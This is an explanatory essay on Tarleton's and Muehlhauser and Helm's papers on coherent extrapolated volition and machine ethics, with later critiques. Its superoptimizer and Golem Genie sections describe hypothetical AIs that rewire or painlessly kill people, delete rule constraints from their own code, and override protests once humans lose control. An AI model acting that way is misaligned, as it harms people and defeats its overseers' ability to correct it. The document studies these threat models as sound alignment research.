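# Two early Singularity Institute papers on coherent extrapolated volition: Tarleton (2010) and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012)

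## Coherent extrapolated volition and the two papers about it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about which goals to give a superintelligent machine, one much smarter than the smartest human. The machine would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), published the proposal in 2004. Two later papers from the institute brought it to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically: a 2010 report by Nick Tarleton and a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. SIAI is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name it announced in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

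### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes three problems in what he calls Friendly AI: choosing an AI's goals, keeping those goals stable while the AI rewrites its own code, and designing a framework for them that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. He ranks choosing the goals second in difficulty. He warns that people enjoy arguing about this problem most, but that the argument is pointless until somebody has solved the technical problems.

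Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but does not help him.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons for saying so. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and will predictably wish he had picked box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and chose A only because he guessed the diamond was there. He would have chosen B if he had known the facts. The first two reasons concern how Fred will feel later, and the other two concern what he wanted when he chose. The example feels easy because all four reasons favor box B.

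Extrapolating Fred's wishes is harder if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. To answer it, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. A slightly different course of learning would produce a different Fred, who would probably write a different AI, and today's Fred might not recognise any of these later Freds. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

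Getting from the Fred who exists to the Fred who could answer requires a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic. It takes in knowledge about Fred, possibly a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is, and produces an account of Fred's volition. Extrapolation is this process of working out what a person's values would be under better conditions. Yudkowsky describes the step between input and output only as "something complicated", and he admits that the name guarantees nothing, since one could give it to a program that pictures Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. The essay describes what the procedure should produce but contains no algorithm for it.

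### The phrases of the definition

Yudkowsky states CEV "in poetic terms", as a series of conditions on our wishes, and then explains each one. The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" applies to a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week of thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

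The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" brings in second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that this explanation is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes one day to hate nobody, and that this hope will grow stronger with the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. More facts about Steve might not have changed the result, which depends on Fred's own wish to be a different sort of person.

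The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the procedure has to model human interaction, rather than extrapolate each person as if they made all their decisions alone. This is because people predictably influence one another, and some of that influence makes them kinder. Yudkowsky concedes that these interactions are probably impossible to predict in practice, but thinks predicting a single person is no easier.

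Yudkowsky then asks that the extrapolation converge and that our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The extrapolation may fail to converge where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, and there he wants the machine to leave the options open and wait. When people's wishes conflict, coherence depends on how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

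The final conditions apply the definition to itself. Our volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it determines what his volition favours. It is also to be "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which Yudkowsky takes to mean that the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

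Any such extrapolation will be unreliable in places, and Yudkowsky introduces three quantities to describe how. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can narrow it down further, your volition about the banana is spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you were denied it. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at this distance. At a long distance, your present self would find the result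 incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky would let people act on each other's extrapolated volition only over short distances. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands, since people extrapolate badly and have an evolved tendency to interfere with others "for their own good". For an AI, he proposes that spread, muddle and distance should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against it. Suppose, for example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down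 rather than guess.

Yudkowsky gave some of these rules a smaller role later in the same essay, so it is unclear how much to rely on them. Two days after writing the essay, he noticed that he had conflated two versions of CEV. One was a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement in which humanity's volition sets the background rules of the world. The other, which he meant to propose, was an initial dynamic, the process an AI runs first to determine its goals. An AI running an initial dynamic would work out what humanity would want it to be, and the answer might be a legislature, a constitution or something that involves no extrapolation. Yudkowsky came to think that his rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly with the Nice Place to Live. If changing a rule requires compromise, then compromise is almost impossible to get rid of, and the programmers' first draft would be too hard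 to improve.

### The two papers

Before Tarleton wrote about CEV, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed in *Machine ethics and superintelligence* that academic machine ethics usually considers machines with abilities between those of current systems and those of humans, and assumes that engineers will develop them step by step within a human society. These assumptions suit the near future, but they may not hold for machines at or above the human level.

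*Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (Tarleton 2010), which the institute issued as a report from San Francisco, takes up that harder case. "Meta-level" means that the programmers build a system to discover which final goals people would, on reflection, want the machine to have, instead of choosing those goals themselves. Tarleton compares this with other ways of creating "artificial moral agents", the field's name for machines that make moral decisions, and identifies parts of the proposal that remain underspecified. He also keeps the idea of an initial dynamic. He explains that the intent is for our volition to "be extrapolated once and acted on", in a passage quoted by crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong. That single extrapolation could produce an ordinary set of goals for the superintelligence to pursue from then on.

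Muehlhauser and Helm wrote for a wider public. *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) fills pages 101 to 126 of *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The book belongs to Springer's Frontiers Collection, a series meant to be accessible to scientifically literate non-specialists. The editors posted an abstract of the chapter (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2011) in November 2011, and the pair shared a draft online for comment the following February. The editors placed the chapter first in the part on concerns about artificial superintelligence, followed by a short reply from Jordi Vallverdú. The book's copyright date is 2012, but Springer released it only in April 2013, so the printed chapter carries the institute's new name.

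The institute also retitled the chapter and reissued it, with what it describes as minor changes, as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012). An intelligence explosion happens when an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. The chapter is a separate introduction to CEV rather than a sequel to Tarleton's report. Muehlhauser and Helm don't cite that report, though they do cite Yudkowsky's essay and two conference papers that Tarleton co-wrote in 2009.

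### Ideal preferences and machine ethics

Muehlhauser and Helm add a connection to moral philosophy. They class CEV among the ideal-preference theories, also called full-information theories, which hold that what is good for someone, or of value, is what they would want under idealized conditions. The usual reason for such a theory is that actual desires often rest on mistakes. In an example from the LessWrong post, someone wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, but it holds bleach.

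John Rawls (1971) identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts, a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

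A simple version of the theory has trouble accounting for people's need for information. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but their fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up. An ideal advisor theory avoids this problem by defining your good as what a fully informed version of you would want for your actual self. Peter Railton (1986) gave an influential statement of this view, in which a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full information and without errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati gave the theory its name in 1995. As crazy88 and co-author note, ideal advisor theories face well-explored objections, the best known of them from the philosopher David Sobel.

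Muehlhauser and Helm also borrow the idea of reflective equilibrium, a term that Rawls made standard. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles, finds that they conflict, and adjusts both until they agree. Muehlhauser and Helm apply this method to preferences. A person's particular preferences and their policies about which preferences to have inform each other, and extrapolation aims at the values that remain once the two have settled.

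Machine ethicists commonly divide their methods into top-down and bottom-up. In top-down methods, programmers give the machine a moral theory or a set of rules. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* gives the examples of utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative and Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. In bottom-up methods, the machine learns from cases or experience, for example by inferring general principles from examples that people have already judged. CEV fits neither description well, because the programmers write down no moral theory and the machine does not simply generalise from what people now approve of. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless groups CEV with bottom-up ethics, because in both the machine acts on the aggregate views of society.

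The choice between such methods is not final for most of the machines this field studies. If a care robot or a trading program turns out to have bad rules, its owners can switch it off and change them. Muehlhauser and Helm write about what they call a machine superoptimizer, a machine far better than humans at achieving its goals, whatever those goals are. They argue that people would be unable to stop such a machine, so its designers would have to get its goals right before it outgrew their control. Tarleton likewise holds that machine ethics becomes especially difficult and important once machines reach at least human-level intelligence. All three reject programming a moral theory directly into such machines, and they try to determine what goals to give a machine that people could no longer correct.

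## Why both papers reject programming a moral theory directly

A programmer who wanted a superintelligent machine to act morally could pick a moral theory, write it in code and make it the machine's goal. Tarleton rejects this plan because it would face "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". Under his meta-level alternative, a system would work out people's goals, so the programmers would not have to decide which theory is right. If people would favor one moral theory on reflection, the system would identify it.

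### Tarleton and artificial moral agents

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) describe some of the philosophical difficulties in *Which consequentialism?*, which examines theories that judge actions by their outcomes. Some machine ethicists had suggested these theories as a basis for moral machines. The paper argues that they contain many "free variables", settings on which people's intuitions conflict. For instance, a utilitarian has to decide whether to maximize total or average happiness, and how much a mouse's pleasure counts. A programmer would have to specify an answer to both questions, even though people can call themselves utilitarians without settling either.

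The paper also compares a machine that implements a theory with a person who professes the same one. The person also has ordinary sympathies and habits, which usually stop them from acting on the theory's strangest implications. A machine built from the explicit principles alone would lack that restraint. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments.

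The abstract of Tarleton's report cites "Wallach & Collin 2007" for the rival ways of creating artificial moral agents. This is almost certainly a mistake for Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. They had already written on the subject with Smit in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), and the 2009 paper cites a 2008 article by the same three when it introduces artificial moral agents. That article first appeared online in 2007, which would explain the date.

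Wallach and Allen did not defend a purely top-down approach. A review of their book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their finding that top-down ethical theorizing is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They also doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to one consistent principle or set of laws, given how complex people's intuitions are. Their first objection, about speed, weakens as computers improve, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm's grows stronger, because they worry about a machine that can work out exactly what a theory requires and then do it.

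### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm write that critics seem able to find repugnant consequences in any consistent set of moral principles. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximize pleasure, implies that you should plug yourself into a pleasure-stimulating machine. A theory of duties might imply that you should not stop to save a car crash victim if you have promised to meet somebody for lunch. When philosophers respond with more sophisticated theories, critics find new counterexamples.

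Muehlhauser and Helm then ask what would happen if something put one of these theories fully into practice. They imagine an unstoppable genie that announces it will return in fifty years to demand a set of consistent moral principles, which it will enforce precisely throughout the universe. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Either way, the choice is permanent. They call it a Golem Genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows orders exactly and with unintended results, such as polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

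Two properties make the genie dangerous. Its superpower lets it reshape reality, and it will reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected. Its literalness means that it recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, so it violates what people regard as common sense. The argument depends on both properties, because people could stop a literal-minded genie that was weak, and they would have much less to fear from a powerful one that shared their common sense.

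Muehlhauser and Helm do not set out their argument in numbered steps. In an essay for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. If something is vastly more powerful than we are, and its goals undermine ours, the result is likely to be doom for us.
2. Any superintelligent machine we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than we are.
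3. Any such machine is likely to have goals that undermine ours.
4. So if we create one, doom for us is likely to follow.

Danaher thinks the first premise is fairly uncontroversial. He notes that some researchers dispute the second because they think people could confine a superintelligent machine to answering questions. Moral theories are relevant to the third, because anyone who proposes to program the machine with the best available theory is claiming that its goals would then be safe. Muehlhauser and Helm try to show that those goals would be unsafe.

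### The superoptimizer test

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine superoptimizer with a given theory as its goal and ask what it would do. For hedonistic utilitarianism, the answer depends on how the programmers define pleasure. Some neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine that maximized this gloss in humans could use surgery or drugs to add it to every sensation, or to a single one that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground. If the programmers defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a digital mind, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at maximum.

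Negative utilitarianism, which aims to minimize suffering, fares no better. The machine could reduce human suffering to zero by painlessly killing everyone.

A theory that tells the machine to satisfy people's desires seems safer, since people do not want to be killed or drugged. Muehlhauser and Helm specify that a desire is satisfied only if what is desired actually happens, so the machine cannot succeed by deceiving people. They argue that it would still satisfy desires better by rewiring people than by building them a utopia, for two reasons.

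A machine programmed to satisfy people's desires could do so more fully by changing those desires than by building a utopia. One reason is that people's preferences are incoherent. If Carla prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the sea, then wherever the machine houses her, she would rather be somewhere else. The other reason is that people's desires conflict. If Ann and Ben both want to win the same chess tournament, at least one of them will be disappointed. Even a utopia that used a planet's worth of resources would leave some desires unmet. But if the machine altered the brains of all three so that they wanted only to lie on the ground, each of them would get everything they wanted, and it would take far fewer resources. The philosopher David Chalmers had warned in 2010 against an AI that fulfills our values by changing them.

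Whether the machine favors rewiring people depends on which desires count. If its score includes whatever desires people have after the operation, rewiring easily scores highest. If it includes only the desires people have now, most people's wish to be left alone counts against the operation, although the conflicts and contradictions remain. Muehlhauser and Helm's example therefore defeats only one version of the theory, and they do not claim more. They go on to recommend another desire-satisfaction theory, which counts the desires people would have after reflection.

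Next they consider rules, which can conflict, as in Asimov's robot stories, or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule, such as never harming humans, gives no guidance when every available action harms someone. Muehlhauser and Helm add an argument specific to superoptimizers. If programmers place the rules outside the machine's goals, as limits on how it may pursue them, the machine will treat the rules as obstacles and could delete them from its code or build new machines without them. If programmers write the rules into the goals, they have to define "harm" and "human", which raises the same trouble as defining "pleasure".

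The remaining option is a bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns ethics from cases. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1982 that a machine could form general theories from many examples of behavior that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that such a machine might learn a pattern that fits all the examples but is not the one its teachers intended. The machine would also create situations unlike any in its training.

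They illustrate this with a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1992). The army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It worked well on photographs from the original set that it had not seen before, but failed on a new set. Somebody eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

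The story is probably a legend. The passage names no researchers and no report, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions, found that the details vary and could not trace any version to an actual experiment. But failures like the one it describes do happen. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks could also identify which hospital an image came from. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

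Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory fails. They list more than a dozen that they have no space to test, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and Kantian ethics, and invite readers to test these themselves. Several of the failures they do describe come more from the definition of a word such as "pleasure" or "harm" than from the theory that uses it. These failures are therefore stronger evidence for the paper's claim that values are hard to specify than evidence that the theories are false.

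### The evidence that people do not know their own values

If people knew what they valued, they might be able to write it down without a moral theory. Muehlhauser and Helm cite three groups of experiments to argue that people do not know what they value, but some of these experiments have held up better than others.

The first is a study of what psychologists call choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Each participant saw fifteen pairs, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and about 26% when the researchers included swaps that people reported later. In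 most of the other cases they explained a choice they had not made. One participant said that he liked the woman's smile, although he had originally chosen a solemn face. (Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as men, but 70 of the 120 were women.)

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other kinds of choice, including moral judgments. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements on a survey form, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked the participants to discuss their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just given. This supports Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion better than the experiment with faces does, since people may not care much which of two strangers is prettier.

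The second group of experiments involves split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, he stood up and left. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the word. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for what a person does. Researchers saw invented explanations like this in several patients, but only a few split-brain patients exist, and these cases alone don't show whether people with intact brains explain themselves in the same way.

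The third group, on smells and cleanliness, is by far the weakest. Muehlhauser and Helm write that people's moral judgments change significantly near freshly baked bread, in a room with a faint smell of novelty fart spray, or when they feel clean. For the bread, they cite Baron and Thomley (1994), which measured how pleasant fragrances affected task performance and helping, not moral judgments. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies in which researchers made people feel disgust and then asked for moral judgments. On average, disgust made judgments very slightly harsher, but the effect vanished when Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

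The cleanliness studies differ even on the direction of the effect. Zhong and colleagues (2010), whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite, found that feeling clean makes people judge others more harshly. Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008) found that it makes them more lenient, but Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated that study with larger samples and found no effect.

Danaher doubts that the psychology adds much to the case against programming a moral theory, and he seems to be right for most theories. A utilitarian does not arrive at utilitarianism by asking people why they prefer one face to another, so people's poor answers don't count against it. The evidence does count against having programmers ask people what they value and record the answers. It also raises a difficulty for any method of extrapolation that relies on people's own accounts of their wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm turn to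 the neuroscience of valuation partly for this reason, hoping to read values from the brain.

### Oesterheld's reply

In *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld observes that much of machine ethics consists of negative results, and gives Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter as an example. He draws a different lesson from these difficulties, arguing that having to write ethics in code is useful because it forces people to give up intuitions that prevent a coherent theory. People also reject some theories because they would find them hard or uncomfortable to live by, and that reason doesn't apply when a machine has to follow the theory instead.

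Oesterheld wants to give up some moral intuitions, including the distinctions between killing and letting die and between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. He thinks nobody can define these distinctions for an arbitrary machine, which may not think in chains of cause and effect as people do. He adds that a powerful AI's victims would care no more about them than people care whether a thunderstorm has good intentions. He therefore discards duty-based theories, along with hedonism, and keeps preference utilitarianism, which says to fulfill the preferences of everyone who has any.

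Critics who use the superoptimizer test usually argue that a machine following some principle would bring about an outcome nobody wants. Oesterheld replies that a machine following this theory would not do so, because it fulfills people's preferences. This reply works against the rewiring example if the machine counts only the preferences people have now. If it also counts the preferences they would have after the operation, a lifetime of perfect satisfaction may outweigh one strong objection beforehand.

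Oesterheld's theory also has free variables. He believes moral standing comes in degrees, so that humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice have stronger ones than bacteria. A programmer would have to decide how much stronger, and with enough bacteria in the world, that decision could determine everything the machine does. He accepts that someone must also define what an object's preferences are, and attempts this in a separate paper. His proposal is closer to CEV than his criticism suggests, because both tell the machine how to find out what people want instead of giving it a list. He notes that Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm would have the machine do this once, to learn ethics from humanity, whereas he would make fulfilling preferences its permanent goal.

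### Would a superintelligent machine be so literal?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputes the premise that an AI would interpret its goals literally. He finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence might mean violence against people who don't consent to it. He writes that if a person proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in bottles, most of us would question that person's sanity.

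Loosemore traces the mistake to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, according to which a machine that has reached a conclusion never considers that its reasoning might be at fault. He argues that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague and its designers fallible, so when the programmers told it that the dopamine drip resulted from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them. He quotes the description of the Golem Genie as proof that Muehlhauser and Helm take the doctrine seriously. He also argues that these scenarios assume a machine that reasons with explicit logical statements and has a goal written in the same form. No such machine had come near human ability, he says, whereas about seven billion people were examples of the alternative, a system with many small interacting parts and no single goal statement.

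A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believes it. On this reading, the machine correctly learns from the protests that people do not want the drip, and perhaps that its programmers made a mistake. It goes ahead anyway because its goal is to produce what its code defines as happiness, and the code does not mention what the programmers meant.

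Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, have since settled part of this dispute in Loosemore's favor. They are made of many small numerical parts, have no explicit goal statement, and usually respond to what a person probably meant. Someone who asks one how to make an office happier will get advice about workloads and meetings, not brain surgery. It is no longer plausible that a far more capable machine would be unable to understand ordinary instructions.

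But Muehlhauser and Helm make two claims under the heading of literalness. The first is that the machine "recognizes only precise specifications". This is a claim about understanding, and language models count against it. The second is that common sense would not guide the machine's pursuit of its goals, which could be true even if the machine understood people well. In the desire-satisfaction example, the machine could know exactly how horrified Ann, Ben and Carla would be, and explain why, but it would still operate on them because doing so satisfies more desires. A language model's good sense about what people want is evidence that developers can build a machine that understands human values, but whether the machine will act on those values depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

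Joe Carlsmith discusses this second claim in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that alien motivations, and perhaps even slightly flawed human-like ones, would be dangerous in the kind of system that worries Yudkowsky. But he thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, and that this aim leaves much more room for error. He thinks it matters most that such an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue. Its long-term goals for the world matter less, and he would mostly prefer that it have none of its own.

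If Carlsmith is right, a machine could fail the superoptimizer test and still be safe, because the test assumes the machine will pursue one final goal with all its power. Muehlhauser and Helm would answer that people can instruct a machine only while they can control it, and their argument is about what happens after they lose control.

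## Coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal-preference theory

After rejecting a machine that satisfies whatever people now desire, Muehlhauser and Helm consider second-order desires, or desires about what to desire, and give three examples. Mary wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he wanted to help people as others do. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury, and wishes he still did.

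Muehlhauser and Helm generalize from these cases. Evolution and culture gave people their values more or less by accident, and people often wish those values were different. A machine might therefore serve the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires in ways they approve of. Mary's craving for cake and her policy about cravings would come into reflective equilibrium. Muehlhauser and Helm identify this as the approach of ideal-preference theories, and cite CEV as an example that Yudkowsky had already suggested for machines.

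The examples make favoring second-order desires look easier to justify than it is. Most readers approve of wanting less cake and more altruism, so they side with the second-order desire. But a man who grew up ashamed of being gay may wish that he desired women, and it is hard to see why that wish should count for more than his attraction to men. As Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher Michael Smith argues that people who ground reasons in desires have no rationale for favoring second-order desires over whichever desire is stronger. Muehlhauser and Helm could reply that the man would lose his wish if he knew more, because his shame rests on false beliefs. That may be right, but this reply relies on added knowledge, rather than the second-order desire, to resolve the conflict.

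Tarleton also relies on an idealized preference, though the abstract of his report does not mention ideal-preference theories. He applies it to the question of which goals a machine should have, whereas the philosophers' theories usually concern what is good for a person. In one variant he describes, which is closer to those theories, a machine would first extrapolate each person separately by correcting factual errors and letting the person reflect. The extrapolated people would then negotiate a combined set of goals.

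### Two of the six advantages

Muehlhauser and Helm list six advantages of extrapolation. It uses what people would want in reflective equilibrium instead of what they want now. It allows for moral progress. It may remove contradictions from a person's preferences and simplify them. The resulting values would therefore suit a machine's goal system better than present ones. The values of different people may also converge to some degree.

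Moral progress is possible only if people's moral views can be wrong. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the view that an action is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view your moral attitudes are always right, so reflection could never improve them. Extrapolation has an advantage over a fixed list of present values because it allows for mistakes. A slaveholder in 1800 could be wrong by the standard of what he would think if he knew more, while a machine with his actual values written into it would preserve slavery forever.

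It is less certain that the change counts as progress, because nothing in the extrapolation procedure ensures that the later opinion is morally better. A cruel person might learn every relevant fact and stay cruel. In a review of Sobel's *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble reports that Sobel accepts a similar consequence of his own theory, that some people could "lack any reason to be decent or moral". Bramble finds this deeply counterintuitive.

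Tarleton says that people's volition is to be extrapolated only once, so all moral progress would have to happen within a single calculation. If the calculation stopped too early, the machine could enforce an incomplete morality, much as it would have enforced the slaveholder's. The extrapolated people might foresee this and ask for goals that can be revised. Yudkowsky's initial dynamic permits such goals but does not guarantee them.

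The claim about simplicity is weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm seem to think they would no longer demand regular doses of ice cream if they could choose their own preferences. That craving comes from natural selection, but so does people's love for their children, and few parents would give that up because of its origin. Reflection can also add values, since someone who becomes convinced that fish feel pain has one more thing to care about. The claim also fits badly with Muehlhauser and Helm's own argument that simple goals, such as maximizing pleasure, leave out most of what people value. Given that argument, they would have good reason to suspect that a short list of extrapolated values was incomplete.

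Muehlhauser and Helm's best evidence comes from neuroscience. The brain seems to assign value to actions in at least two ways. A "model-free" system favors actions that brought rewards before, while a "model-based" system evaluates actions by predicting where they will lead. The two systems can value the same action differently, which may explain why people choose inconsistently. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the model-based system may contain a hidden, consistent set of values that people would endorse on reflection. However, consistent values can still be complicated, and people can use model-based planning to pursue ends they regret.

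The case for CEV may not depend on this advantage. Muehlhauser returned to the subject with crazy88 in the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, and Yudkowsky commented on it at length. Yudkowsky mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which do not obviously reduce to one another. He wants a machine to learn values from people because a programmer who wrote out a list might forget one. This reason applies however complicated the values turn out to be.

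### Constituting value, indicating it, and aiming at it

Whether objections to ideal-preference theories also count against CEV depends on what someone claims about ideal preferences. Ideal advisor theorists usually claim that they constitute value, so something is good for you because your ideal self would want it for you. A more modest claim is that they are evidence of value, as a wise friend's advice is. An engineer needs to claim that they are a usable design target, meaning that a machine could work them out at least roughly and that acting on them would turn out well. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, ideal preferences might constitute value but be useless to an engineer because no machine could compute them.

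Muehlhauser and crazy88 treat CEV as a source of evidence about value. They write that a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, but that CEV is only a technique for finding out what is of value to someone with reasonable accuracy. Tarleton's remark fits this reading, since a machine that extrapolates once to choose its goals doesn't need a definition of the good. But if the technique is used only once, inaccuracies can't be corrected in the usual way, by noticing mistakes and trying again.

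Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a design target. In 2004 he introduced Friendliness as "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do", and in his comments on the post he explains what such an objective requires. A chess program can't act on an instruction to make good moves, but a programmer can define a winning position in terms a computer can check and have the program search for moves that lead to one. No computer can search every possible game, but with the definition the programmer knows what to approximate.

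He illustrates the comparable procedure for helping people with the example of someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. A machine with an accurate model of that person predicts that they will drink it. If the machine can separate what the person ultimately wants from what they believe, it can replace those beliefs with its own knowledge and run the model again. The model then predicts that the person would choose water. The example works because one belief is plainly false and nobody doubts what the person wants. Yudkowsky says that an accurate model of a human being would be very messy, and that inserting facts and running it forward might not be enough to produce coherent wishes.

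Muehlhauser and Helm describe CEV as a possible goal system for the world's first AI able to improve itself into a superoptimizer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which gives Yudkowsky's later view, describes CEV as too complicated for the first AI anyone tries to build. In his view, the first AI should probably be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators. Everyone on the project might then accept CEV as a target for their second AI.

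The restriction concerns engineering. The Arbital page still describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence, for someone who trusts their ability to align it perfectly. It also refers readers to a corresponding metaethical theory called extrapolated volition. So Yudkowsky can't dismiss the philosophers' objections just because CEV is a design.

### Sobel's four objections

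Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is "unworkable" to identify a person's well-being with what they would prefer if they were fully informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether each of four objections from the article threatens Personal CEV, their name for the extrapolated volition of one person. If a machine has to extrapolate individuals before it can combine humanity's wishes, a failure at that first step could undermine the whole proposal.

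They call the first objection "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so the fully informed versions of you at twenty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to trade off their preferences. Full information might bring them into agreement, but somebody would have to show that it does.

The next two objections concern experience. Sobel holds that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has traveled the world, for example, can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in one village and know of nothing else. Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is amnesia. The ideal self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

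He objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the ideal self might still misjudge it. He also objects that the process might drive the ideal self insane. Requiring the ideal self to stay sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to you to determine what is good for you might go insane.

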